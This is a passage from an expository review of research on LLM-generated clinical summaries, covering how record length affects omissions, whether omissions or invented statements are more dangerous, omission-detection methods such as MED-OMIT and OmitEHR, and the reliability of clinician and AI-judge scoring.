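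Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes in different words. The prompt didn't ask for a shorter text, so a perfect rewrite would have kept every fact. The models rewrote each note twice, once as a whole and once in chunks of about 150 words. Gemini 2.5 then split a small sample of the originals and rewrites into single facts and checked each version against the other. These are the results for the long notes, which had more than 2,000 words:

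| Model | Facts kept, whole note | Facts kept, in chunks | Rewritten facts supported, whole note | Rewritten facts supported, in chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.9% | 77.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |

When Llama rewrote a long note as a whole, it lost more than two-thirds of the facts, in effect producing an unrequested summary. Its output contained about 101 facts per note, compared with 297 when it worked in chunks. Mistral lost far less, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

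Working in chunks also introduced more errors. A model that sees only part of a note may guess at something that another part makes clear. The share of Llama's facts that were unsupported rose from 9.6% to 13.2%. Because it also wrote nearly three times as many facts, the number of unsupported ones rose from about 10 to 39 per note.

These percentages come from only five long notes, and both models are small and old. A much larger test in the same paper had a similar result. The researchers trained software to assign diagnosis codes from the discharge summaries of 122,278 patients, and it scored 4 to 10 points lower with notes the models had rewritten whole. Rewriting in chunks closed much of that gap. Predictions of death in hospital or readmission hardly changed, which suggests that the rewritten notes kept the general picture of the patient but lost the details, so a doctor who skims one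 might not notice anything wrong.

The best evidence that the extra text itself makes models less accurate comes from a test of question answering. In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used the records of 976 pregnancies to write 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions during care. Each of 17 models answered every question once with only the relevant evidence and once with the patient's full history up to the decision. All 17 did worse with the full history, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%.

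The patient and the question were the same both times, so sicker patients can't explain the drop. Having to condense more text can't explain it either, because the answer was a single option. The histories averaged about 31,000 tokens and the smallest input limit was 75,000, so few histories can have exceeded the limit. That leaves the difficulty of finding the relevant evidence in a long history. However, the short version was also easier because someone had already worked out which facts the decision depended on.

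Models can do worse when given less text. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with only the records from the day of the decision. Those records were shorter but often lacked something important from an earlier visit.

### Evidence that length makes little difference

In the emergency department study by Golchini and colleagues, the total length of the notes had almost no correlation with the accuracy (0.05), completeness (0.04) or usefulness (0.09) of GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries. With 99 patients, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.24, so a decline as steep as the one in Wisconsin is unlikely, but a mild one is possible.

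The design may also have limited how much text the model had to read, even for patients with long records. The model could use at most seven notes, one of each type. It first chose the relevant notes by their titles, and on average it used only 53% of those available.

Longer progress notes, which doctors write during a stay to record how the patient is doing, were associated with less complete summaries. The size of the correlation is uncertain because the paper describes it as negative but prints it as 0.229, without a minus sign. The model also read the progress note for only 19% of patients, so difficulty processing a long note can't explain the less complete summaries for most of the others. Those summaries may have missed something in the unread note, or patients with long progress notes may have had more complicated illnesses. The correlation could also be due to chance, because seven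 note types and four quality scores make 28 correlations, and one or two of those would normally look significant even if length had no effect.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) studied an app in which patients record their symptoms, medicines, temperature and mood. The authors work for the company that makes the app. Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarised the entries for clinicians, and a Mistral model scored 103 of the summaries. Faithfulness fell only slightly as the input or the summary got longer, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.13. But nearly 80% of the summaries had a perfect faithfulness score, which left little variation for length to explain.

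Completeness was more strongly correlated with summary length. Longer summaries scored higher, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.44, as one would expect if shorter summaries have to omit things. But the completeness score was a poor measure of missing clinical facts. When the researchers read the low-scoring summaries, they found that most had lost points for not repeating the patient's name, which the prompt required in every sentence.

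In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) report the most precise result against an effect of length. They gave GPT-5 a hospital discharge summary and the name of a diagnosis or procedure, and asked whether the text supported it. Across 823 such pairs, the correlation between text length and GPT-5's accuracy was 0.02 (90% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07), so any effect of length on this task was tiny.

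The way Yang and colleagues chose their cases may have hidden an effect of text length. To make the test hard, they looked for diagnoses that were listed in patients' billing codes but that two earlier models had failed to find in the text. If two models miss a diagnosis in a short text, it is probably hard to recognise for a reason other than length, such as being implied by a list of medicines. The short texts in the test may therefore have been unusually difficult.

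The task was also easier than summarising in one way, because GPT-5 was told what to look for. If the question is whether Mrs Hale takes an anticoagulant, a model can search a long chart for anticoagulants. To summarise the chart, it has to find the apixaban without being told that it matters, and then choose it over other facts because space is limited. In the pregnancy test, the models were told which decision to make but had to work out which facts it depended on, and the full history did lower their accuracy. Length probably does more harm the more a model has to work out for itself what is relevant.

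### Four possible causes

If a hospital finds that its system leaves out more from long records than from short ones, the difference could have at least four causes, and each needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input limit cuts off part of the record | Save a copy of the text that reached the model | Most of the missing facts were never in that text |
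| The summary is too short for the record | Summarise the same record with several word limits | Omissions fall as the limit rises |
| Irrelevant text distracts the model | Add routine notes to a record and keep the word limit the same | Omissions rise although the important facts haven't changed |
| Sicker patients have longer records and more facts that matter | Compare long and short records with the same number of important facts | The difference mostly disappears |

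The fourth cause can make a system look worse on long records even if it handles every fact equally well. If a model leaves out 5% of important facts at random, a summary for a patient like Mrs Hale, with eight such facts, has a 34% chance of lacking at least one. For a patient with 30, the chance is 79%. A hospital therefore needs to know both the omission rate per fact and the share of summaries that are incomplete.

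The studies in Wisconsin, the emergency department and the cancer app each compared different patients, and none controlled for how many important facts a record contained, so they can't separate the effect of sicker patients from the other causes. The comparison by Bedi and colleagues can't either, because the kind of record, its length and the compression ratio all change together. Xiang and colleagues kept the patient and the question the same, which makes theirs the strongest design for detecting distraction.

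Liu, Soni and Nguyen kept the note the same, so sicker patients can't explain their result either. But splitting a note gives the model less text to deal with at a time and also less opportunity to shorten the note without being asked, and the study can't show which mattered more. None of these studies gave a model the same record with several word limits, although that would be the simplest way to measure the effect of compression.

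To run the tests on Mrs Hale's record, a hospital could first summarise it unchanged, perhaps 50 times to allow for random variation between runs. If 48 summaries include her apixaban, the hospital could add 60 pages of routine nursing observations and repeat the test with the same word limit. If only 35 now include it, and the saved input still contains the medication list, distraction is the likely cause. If a higher word limit brings the number back to 48, the hospital can correct the problem without changing the model.

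The right solution depends on the cause. If the summary is too short, a larger input limit doesn't help, and allowing a longer summary doesn't help if the software never selected the note. For distraction, Xiang and colleagues got the best results by having the model first identify the decision it faced and then search the record for relevant facts.

### How to report the results

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of record and, within each kind, for short, medium and long records. They should choose the length bands before they see the scores, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can often make a difference appear or disappear. For each band, readers need the number of records, the compression ratio, the share of records that the software truncated, the omission rate per important fact and the share of summaries with at least one serious omission. A hospital can then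 weight the bands by its own mix of patients.

A random sample usually contains too few long records to estimate precisely how often their summaries fail. If a test includes only 20 long records and five of their summaries have a serious omission, the estimated rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Researchers should deliberately include a larger share of long records and correct for that when they calculate an overall average.

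The comparisons with doctors in London and San Francisco mostly involved stays of a few days. Those results are good evidence for patients like Mrs Hale, but a hospital shouldn't assume they apply to someone who spent two months in intensive care.

Automatic checks for errors can have the same weakness. Bedi and colleagues set CARE to miss unsupported sentences in no more than 15% of summaries. When they tuned it on the shorter records in their multi-note discharge collection and tested it on the longer ones, the rate was 17.5%. It stayed below 15% for the other four kinds of text.

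Doctors' summaries may also get worse as records get longer, so comparisons with doctors need separate results for each length band too. The little evidence so far is mixed. In the study by Golchini and colleagues, physicians' one-liners were more complete when the patient had longer notes (a correlation of 0.23), while the AI's were not. But in the Stony Brook study of longer hospital stays, GPT-5.2 left out fewer clinically relevant facts than the doctors.

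## Are omissions a greater danger than invented statements?

Most studies that count both kinds of error find more omissions than invented statements. That alone doesn't make omissions the greater danger, because one kind may do more harm each time it occurs, and because the number of omissions depends on who decides which facts were important.

### How often each kind occurs

In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten physicians in San Diego tested Epic's chart summaries on recent patients' records in August and September 2024 and wrote comments on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic and found 46 mentions of missing information and only five of hallucinations or other false statements. One summary left out that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned this.

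These figures count comments rather than errors. The physicians wrote about whatever they noticed, so they may have missed errors of both kinds. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The reviewers counted 27 complaints about technical limits separately from the 46, but some of the missing facts may have been in notes that didn't fit. A current model could have a very different ratio.

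One of the five false statements was about a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The paper describes this error in two conflicting ways. In the physician's comment, the cardiologist's note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". In the discussion, the summary substituted "severe" for "moderate", which normally means that the note had "moderate" and the summary had "severe". Understating the disease could delay a valve replacement, while overstating it could lead to unnecessary tests. The comment is probably more reliable, since the physician had just read the note.

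Other studies also found more omissions than invented statements, but the ratio varied from nine to one in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues to almost even in the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues checked. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and clinician summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care at an Indian hospital. The AI's summaries had 1,010 omissions and 74 statements that the record contradicted or didn't support, while the clinicians' summaries had 2,703 omissions and 166 such statements. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o mini wrote the AI's summaries and also scored both sets. It scored them against a list of 72 items that a summary might need, so an invention about anything else would not have counted.

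In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), omissions made up 23.1% of the 618 errors reported, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The researchers, who work at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial ambient scribes. They used AI models to flag possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, then a panel of models to try to refute each one. The 618 errors are those the panel did not refute.

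Much of that gap may come from how strict the reviewers were. Told to reject any finding they could reasonably refute, the panel upheld 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors. A reviewing model given a lenient instruction upheld 79.0% of the same sample. Omissions were especially likely to be rejected under the strict standard. It is easier to argue that a missing fact didn't matter than that a wrong dose was right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that 6.1% of proposed omissions survived, compared with 24.6% of fabrications and 32.2% of wrong doses.

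The share of notes with an omission seems steadier, at 15.4% for the three scribes and 18% in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues. Omissions are common, but whether they make up most errors depends heavily on the review standard.

### Faithful summaries with half the concepts missing

A summary can be almost perfectly faithful and still leave out a lot. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn 52 discharge summaries of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis into dated timelines. After human reviewers corrected the timelines, the model wrote a shorter summary from each. An AI judge put all 52 shorter summaries in the top band for faithfulness, which required at least 95% of the claims to be faithful, and found only five distorted claims in total. But separate software found only 51.9% of the sources' medical concepts in the summaries. The judge's scores could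 not reflect this gap because it had been instructed not to penalise omissions.

Much of the missing half was left out deliberately, because the prompt excluded laboratory results, vital signs, examination findings, allergies and most of the patient's earlier history. Under those rules, a summary of Mrs Hale's record would omit her low haemoglobin and penicillin allergy but could still receive a perfect score for faithfulness. The rules also excluded descriptions of patients' mood, which doctors usually record as examination findings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mood is central to psychiatric care and suggest including significant changes in mood. They also note that other clinicians might have had different priorities from the two who wrote the rules.

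The 51.9% is therefore not an omission rate. Leaving out an allergy counts the same as leaving out a normal pulse in that figure, and neither omission affects the faithfulness score. The two numbers don't show whether the summaries kept the facts the next clinician would need.

### Why omissions are hard to detect

An omission leaves no sentence to check against the record, and Fox and colleagues measured how much this affects AI judges. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The judge read the transcript and scored both notes, and it should have scored the flawed copy lower. Eight versions of the judge did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

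Asking the judge to look for missing information helped only slightly, as did asking it eight times and combining the answers. Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones worked better. The software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. A system that did this in several steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. These figures may be slightly optimistic because Fox and colleagues set the cut-offs for both methods after seeing the results.

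A list of facts also isn't enough for a long hospital stay, because most facts in the chart don't belong in the summary, and a person or software has to decide which ones do.

### MED-OMIT: importance as an effect on the diagnosis

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, proposed judging a fact by what it contributes to a diagnosis. Their method works on the part of a visit note that summarises the patient's history and symptoms. A language model does most of the work:

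1. It reads the conversation between patient and doctor and lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. It splits the conversation into single facts and marks those that the summary leaves out. A fact counts as omitted even if only part of it is missing, such as "severe" from "severe pain".
3. It rates each fact as critical, important or other. Omitting the fact costs 1, 0.5 or 0.1 points respectively.
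4. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that support or contradict it, and then subdivides the groups by underlying process, such as inflammation. A fact in a subgroup of *n* facts gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.
5. The penalty for an omitted fact is its importance score or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger. The software adds up the penalties.

As a formula, with *i* as the importance score of fact *f* and *u*₀ to *u*ₖ as its uniqueness scores:

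total penalty = Σ max(*i*, *u*₀, …, *u*ₖ), for all omitted facts *f*

The uniqueness score increases the penalty for omitting the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis. The penalty for omitting a patient's love of iceberg lettuce would normally be 0.1 points, but it is a full point if that is the only fact that points to *Listeria*, a foodborne infection. Pain and swelling in the same place each have a uniqueness of only 0.5 because both suggest inflammation, so a doctor who reads about one can still suspect the cause.

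One test case was Stephanie, a 49-year-old with fatigue and dizziness. GPT-4's summary left out her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three details scored at 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers she ate on the way, and the fact that she had no trouble breathing. The haemoglobin accounts for more than half of the 1.8-point total, whereas a simple count would have given all five omissions equal weight.

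Weighting the omissions made surprisingly little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models. GPT-4 omitted the fewest facts, with a mean of 3.7 per summary and a mean penalty of 2.4. Llama 2 70B omitted the most, with a mean of 9.8 and a mean penalty of 6.5. The average penalty per omission was between 0.62 and 0.66 points for every model, so counting omissions without weights ranks the models in the same order. The weights seem more useful for deciding which omissions to fix in a single summary than for choosing between models.

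Three doctors checked MED-OMIT's decisions on 330 facts from role-played conversations. They agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. The second figure is probably too high, because the form showed the system's rating and the doctors changed it only if they disagreed. They answered the question about missing facts without a suggested answer.

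A larger problem is that doctors use summaries for more than diagnosis. Mrs Hale's apixaban neither supports nor contradicts pneumonia, so MED-OMIT might deduct only 0.1 points for leaving it out, even though the omission is dangerous. Omitting her lung nodule would probably lead to a full-point deduction, but only if the model had listed lung cancer as a possible diagnosis.

### OmitEHR: importance learned from past summaries

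Lin and colleagues took a different approach in OmitEHR. Doctors' past hospital summaries show which facts they thought worth including, and OmitEHR learns from them how likely a doctor would be to include a given sentence. They call this probability the sentence's salience.

The notes came from 5,000 internal medicine stays at one academic hospital and contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5 mini compared each sentence with the doctor's summary of that stay, called the brief hospital course. It labelled 5.9% as directly stated in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. A smaller model then learned to predict whether a sentence belonged to either of the first two groups, using its wording, its position in the record and the sentences around it.

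For a new patient, OmitEHR checks an AI-written summary in four steps:

1. It splits the patient's notes into sentences and gives each one a salience score.
2. It keeps the 100 sentences with the highest scores, after removing exact duplicates.
3. A language model compares each of the 100 with the AI's summary and gives it a coverage label: 2 if the summary states it directly, 1 if it is indirectly related and 0 if the summary doesn't cover it.
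4. It flags the sentences labelled 0 as possible omissions.

In set notation, this is:

*O*(*B*) = TopK(*S*; *f*ₛₐₗ) ∩ {*s* ∈ *S* : *f*_cov(*s*, *B*) = 0}

Here *S* is the set of all sentences in the record, *B* is the AI's summary, *K* is 100, *f*ₛₐₗ is the salience score and *f*_cov is the coverage label. The symbol ∩ means a sentence must be in both sets, so OmitEHR flags it only if it is salient and missing from the summary. If doctors usually mention anticoagulants, a sentence about Mrs Hale's apixaban should pass both tests. Her bad night is also missing from the draft, but in a record of normal length it would be unlikely to rank among the 100 most salient sentences.

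The language model checks at most 100 sentences, which keeps the cost down. Checking one summary took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth as much as having a language model judge the importance of every sentence.

The cut-off also prevents OmitEHR from flagging sentences outside the top 100. The test records averaged about 219 sentences labelled as directly or indirectly included, and the top 100 contained 52% of them. Some of the rest probably repeated other sentences or added only minor detail. When Lin and colleagues trained the model only on directly stated sentences, the top 100 contained 78.5% of those.

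OmitEHR can also learn doctors' bad habits. If doctors at the hospital often forgot to mention lung nodules found by chance, the model would learn to treat such nodules as unimportant, and Mrs Hale's might never be checked.

### How far clinicians agree about what matters

To test OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians with access to the full notes independently judged whether each of the ten highest-ranked flags for each summary was a clinically meaningful omission.

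| Verdict | Flags (of 250) | Mean per summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both clinicians: a real omission | 71 | 2.8 |
| Only one clinician: a real omission | 70 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 109 | 4.4 |

OmitEHR found 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, and 2.8 that both confirmed. The method in which a language model judged importance found 3.3 and 0.7. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, which is strong evidence that a current kind of model still leaves out things doctors care about.

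The clinicians' agreement on these verdicts was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. They agreed better, at 0.647, when Lin and colleagues checked the training labels by asking how far the doctor's summary reflected a given sentence from the notes. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the second gives partial credit for near misses, but they suggest that clinicians find it easier to agree on whether a fact is in a summary than on whether it should be. Clinicians rejected 179 of OmitEHR's flags, 146 of them because the information was unimportant. On the training-label question, GPT-5 mini's labels matched the clinicians' less well, at 0.454 and 0.414, so the salience model was trained on imperfect examples.

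The figure of 5.6 could be too low, because nobody read the whole records to look for omissions that OmitEHR had missed, and the clinicians saw only ten flags per summary. It could also be too high. The test included no unimportant sentences as controls, so it didn't measure how readily the clinicians would call any sentence an omission. Each flag came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made the flagged sentence seem more important. OmitEHR also removes only exact duplicates, so two differently worded sentences about the same missing fact could count as two omissions.

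### The case that invented statements are worse

An invented statement can stop a doctor from looking further. If a summary doesn't mention an anticoagulant, a careful family doctor can check the medication list or ask Mrs Hale. But if the summary states that her bronchoscopy was normal, the doctor has no reason to look for the report and may decide that she doesn't need the test.

The three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made some errors of this kind. Two of them recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, but the note still included an examination section describing the rash. A doctor who saw the patient a week later might compare the rash with findings from an examination that never took place. In another consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given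 although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

This argument is weaker when readers take an omission to mean that there was nothing to report. A family doctor who reads a discharge summary with no follow-up plan may reasonably assume that the patient doesn't need one. Mrs Hale's draft lists no anticoagulant, so a reader could conclude that she isn't taking one. That false conclusion is as dangerous as it would be if the model had written it.

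People who worry less about omissions can also point out that a summary is supposed to leave things out. The San Diego physicians who complained about missing information also complained 17 times about irrelevant information and six times about length. One objected to a list of problems that had nothing to do with the patient's colonoscopy, including bunions and chickenpox. If developers respond to every reported omission by adding text, readers may miss the apixaban even when the summary includes it.

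This is a good objection to scores that count every absent fact, such as the 51.9% in CliniCIRCA. It doesn't apply to facts such as the apixaban, which almost any doctor would want to see. The difficult cases are in between, such as the 70 flags on which the two clinicians in the OmitEHR study disagreed.

### Weighting errors by severity

One way to compare the two kinds of error is to multiply the number of each by its average harm. If a system makes nine omissions for every hallucination, the average hallucination has to be nine times as harmful as the average omission for the totals to be equal. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, which had about that ratio, hallucinations were only 2.6 times as likely as omissions to be major, so omissions probably did more harm in total. In the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, the two were almost equally common, so hallucinations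 would be the greater danger if they were even modestly more harmful on average. The answer depends on the system, so a hospital needs to know how often the one it uses makes each kind of error and how harmful those errors are.

The calculation also requires graders to agree on severity. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). With written criteria, two graders reached 0.662. The criteria probably explain much of the improvement, but the second test also used different graders and a larger set of details. A physician on the research team then graded 20 facts by the same criteria without seeing the models' grades. The physician's grades matched theirs on 14 facts and were one step away on the other six.

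Even with agreed grades, a total score can hide a serious error. Under MED-OMIT's weights, leaving out ten facts like Stephanie's cheeseburgers carries the same penalty as leaving out her low haemoglobin. A system could improve its total by including more trivia while still missing the haemoglobin. Hospitals should therefore count major omissions and major unsupported statements separately, alongside any weighted total. Separate counts also help developers choose a fix, because allowing longer summaries might reduce omissions but would not stop a scribe from inventing an examination.

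## Can the scores themselves be trusted?

A hospital's counts of major omissions and unsupported statements depend on reviewers, who often disagree about what they have found. Average ratings, fact-by-fact checks and comparisons of repeated runs are only as reliable as the clinicians or AI models that do the scoring.

### How researchers validate a rating scale

A rating scale should be reliable, meaning that different raters give the same summary similar scores. It should also be valid, meaning that the scores reflect what matters about a summary. Reliability alone isn't enough, because raters who all rewarded neat formatting would agree closely and still miss Mrs Hale's apixaban.

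*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes how researchers built one such scale, PDSQI-9, from an older scale for doctors' notes. Over three rounds, a panel of nine physicians, data scientists and other specialists adapted the older scale to the errors language models make. Epic, which sells AI summaries, was one of the organisations involved.

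The nine items cover citations, accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation, clarity, brevity, synthesis and stigmatising language. Most have a scale from 1 to 5 with a written description of each point. For thoroughness, a 5 means nothing relevant is missing, a 3 means one fact that could change the patient's care is missing, and a 1 means more than one such fact is missing. Mrs Hale's draft leaves out both the nodule and the apixaban, so it would get a 1.

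Seven physicians tested the scale after training on worked examples. They produced 779 ratings of 200 summaries, many of which had more than one rater. The paper mistakenly reports 779 as the number of summaries. The median time per rating, including reading the patient's notes, was 10.9 minutes for junior physicians and 9.8 for senior ones, so the whole set took roughly 140 hours.

The scores had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867. An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between the raters. It doesn't mean that the physicians agreed 87% of the time. This ICC also describes the average of five physicians' scores, and averaging cancels out much of their disagreement. With *k* as the number of raters, the reliability of a single rater's score is:

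ICC ÷ [*k* − (*k* − 1) × ICC]

For PDSQI-9, the reliability of a single rater's scores is 0.867 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.867), or 0.57. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters after allowing for chance, was almost the same at 0.575. A hospital that has one physician rate each summary should expect reliability of about 0.57, and only about 0.43 for accuracy or thoroughness.

This kind of ICC also does not reflect how strict each rater is. If one physician always scored a point lower than the others, the ICC would not change. That matters little when the same people compare two products, but it matters more if a summary needs at least a 4 to pass.

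The figure is also high partly because the researchers included deliberately bad summaries, which are easy to tell from good ones. If a real product's summaries varied half as much in quality and the raters disagreed just as much, the ICC for five raters would fall to about 0.62.

There is less evidence for validity. Experts chose the items, and the scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the study included deliberately bad summaries. The study didn't test whether doctors make worse decisions with low-scoring summaries, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

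### Agreement among 31 clinicians

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) used a much larger panel. In this study from Ghent, 31 Flemish clinicians each evaluated GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 discharge letters, which were real but altered to protect privacy. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, then gave an overall rating from 1 to 4.

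The ICC for all the yes-or-no questions together was 0.945, which looks almost perfect, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the layout questions, many of which nearly always got the same answer. Averaging seems a simpler explanation. If the ICC describes the reliability of the average of all 31 clinicians' answers, the formula above gives an ICC of 0.36 for a single clinician, the same as the median kappa. The content questions show the same pattern.

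| Score | Raters averaged | ICC of the average | Implied reliability of one rater | Published agreement between individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDSQI-9, overall | 5 | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |
| PDSQI-9, thoroughness | 5 | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| PDSQI-9, accuracy | 5 | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Ghent, all yes-or-no questions | 31 | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ghent, content questions | 31 | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
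| Ghent, overall rating | 31 | 0.776 | 0.10 | – |

On this reading, one clinician's overall rating gave almost no information about which of the 30 summaries were better. That may be partly because one model wrote them all from one prompt, so they probably didn't differ much in quality. Few studies can average 31 opinions. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang and Ko, August 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers about health and found that most panels had five members or fewer. With five clinicians, the reliability of the Ghent overall rating would be about 0.36.

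The clinicians also disagreed about hallucinations, which they reported in 3.1% of their answers about content, with a kappa of 0.235. At that level, if one clinician marks something as a hallucination, a second would mark it too only about a quarter of the time.

Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. One letter listed vitamin D among the patient's medicines on admission but not at discharge. The summary described it as "unchanged", which only some of the clinicians considered a hallucination. A stricter definition of hallucination would settle such cases in advance.

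Raters can also disagree because they want different things. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, February 2026) reported ratings of plain-language summaries of notes about 50 children in cardiac intensive care. Parents of other heart patients rated the summaries' helpfulness at 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4, depending on the question, while cardiologists rated their helpfulness to families at 2.97. The parents may have been right, since the summaries were for people like them. But they weren't asked to judge accuracy, and a summary they found helpful could still contain a mistake.

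### How an AI judge works

A hospital that discharges 100 patients a day would need about 18 hours of physician time daily to rate each summary once with the PDSQI-9. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds per summary, so it could rate all 100 in under 40 minutes.

The judge usually receives the source record, the summary, a criterion and a scale. Some judges get a reference summary instead of the record. The prompt may also include a few summaries with scores already attached. In Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, for instance, the judge saw three such examples and had to answer with a single number, such as 4.3. Software then looked at the other numbers the judge might have written and calculated a weighted average:

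score = Σ (probability × possible score) ÷ Σ probability

If the judge gave 4.0 a probability of 60% and 3.0 a probability of 20%, and the software ignored the remaining 20%, the score would be (2.4 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 3.75. Other judges choose the better of two summaries or decide whether a summary contains a particular kind of error.

### How well AI judges agree with experts

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* set aside 40 of its 200 summaries for testing. Its o3-mini judge had an ICC of 0.818 with clinicians on PDSQI-9, and the median score difference was zero. This is a good result for overall quality, but one figure for the whole scale can hide poor agreement on an individual item.

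Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, found that agreement on scores differed greatly between criteria. Six models summarised the records of 30 patients in Moscow for radiologists who were about to interpret an abdominal CT scan. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, and six AI judges rated the 180 summaries. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, reached 0.76 for relevance and 0.73 for completeness, but was between 0.37 and 0.55 for hallucinations.

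Those last figures are worse than they look. For two sets of ratings, W is related to the rank correlation ρ as follows:

W = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Two unrelated sets therefore score about 0.5. The study seems to have compared each judge with the radiologists' consensus. If so, scores of 0.37 to 0.55 correspond to correlations of roughly −0.26 to 0.10, which is practically no agreement, and the 0.76 for relevance corresponds to only 0.52.

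The hallucination scale itself is in some doubt. The published definition gives a 1 to a summary that contains a hallucination, yet the model with the best ratings on the other criteria also had the highest hallucination score, 0.90. If the radiologists and the judges read the scale in opposite directions, their true agreement could be higher than reported.

The individual mistakes are still worrying. One judge missed an invented statement that a patient abused alcohol. Another wrongly reported that the record had no chest X-ray from 4 April 2025.

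Other recent results are more favourable:

- *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.852) when a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories.
- *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared a judge's scores for AI-written clinical notes with physicians' scores and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 on one of its two datasets.
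- Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, found strong agreement with the clinicians, and then applied the models to 107,000 summaries.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring instructions and models. AI judges seem to do best on narrow questions with explicit criteria.

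Completeness can be harder to judge than accuracy, even for the same judge. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which tested answers to patients' questions about their eyes, a judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 for accuracy but 0.436 for completeness. A junior ophthalmologist's kappa with the senior one was lower than the judge's for accuracy (0.664) but higher for completeness (0.572). *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. That seems right, because a hospital that wants to detect omissions learns little from a judge's good record on grammar or accuracy.

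### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Like a model that writes summaries, an AI judge can be perfectly repeatable and still make the same mistake every time.

Agreement with experts can also mislead when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are false. A judge that never reports an error misses all 30 but still agrees with a perfect expert on the other 970, or 97%. A second judge that finds 27 of the 30 but wrongly rejects 100 true statements agrees on only 897, or 89.7%. A hospital that wants to protect patients might well prefer the second judge.

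In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models as judges of German clinical texts that experts had already assessed. In letters to cancer patients, the share of clinical errors that a judge found ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that found 90% of the errors had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, at 0.517, compared with a median of about 0.84.

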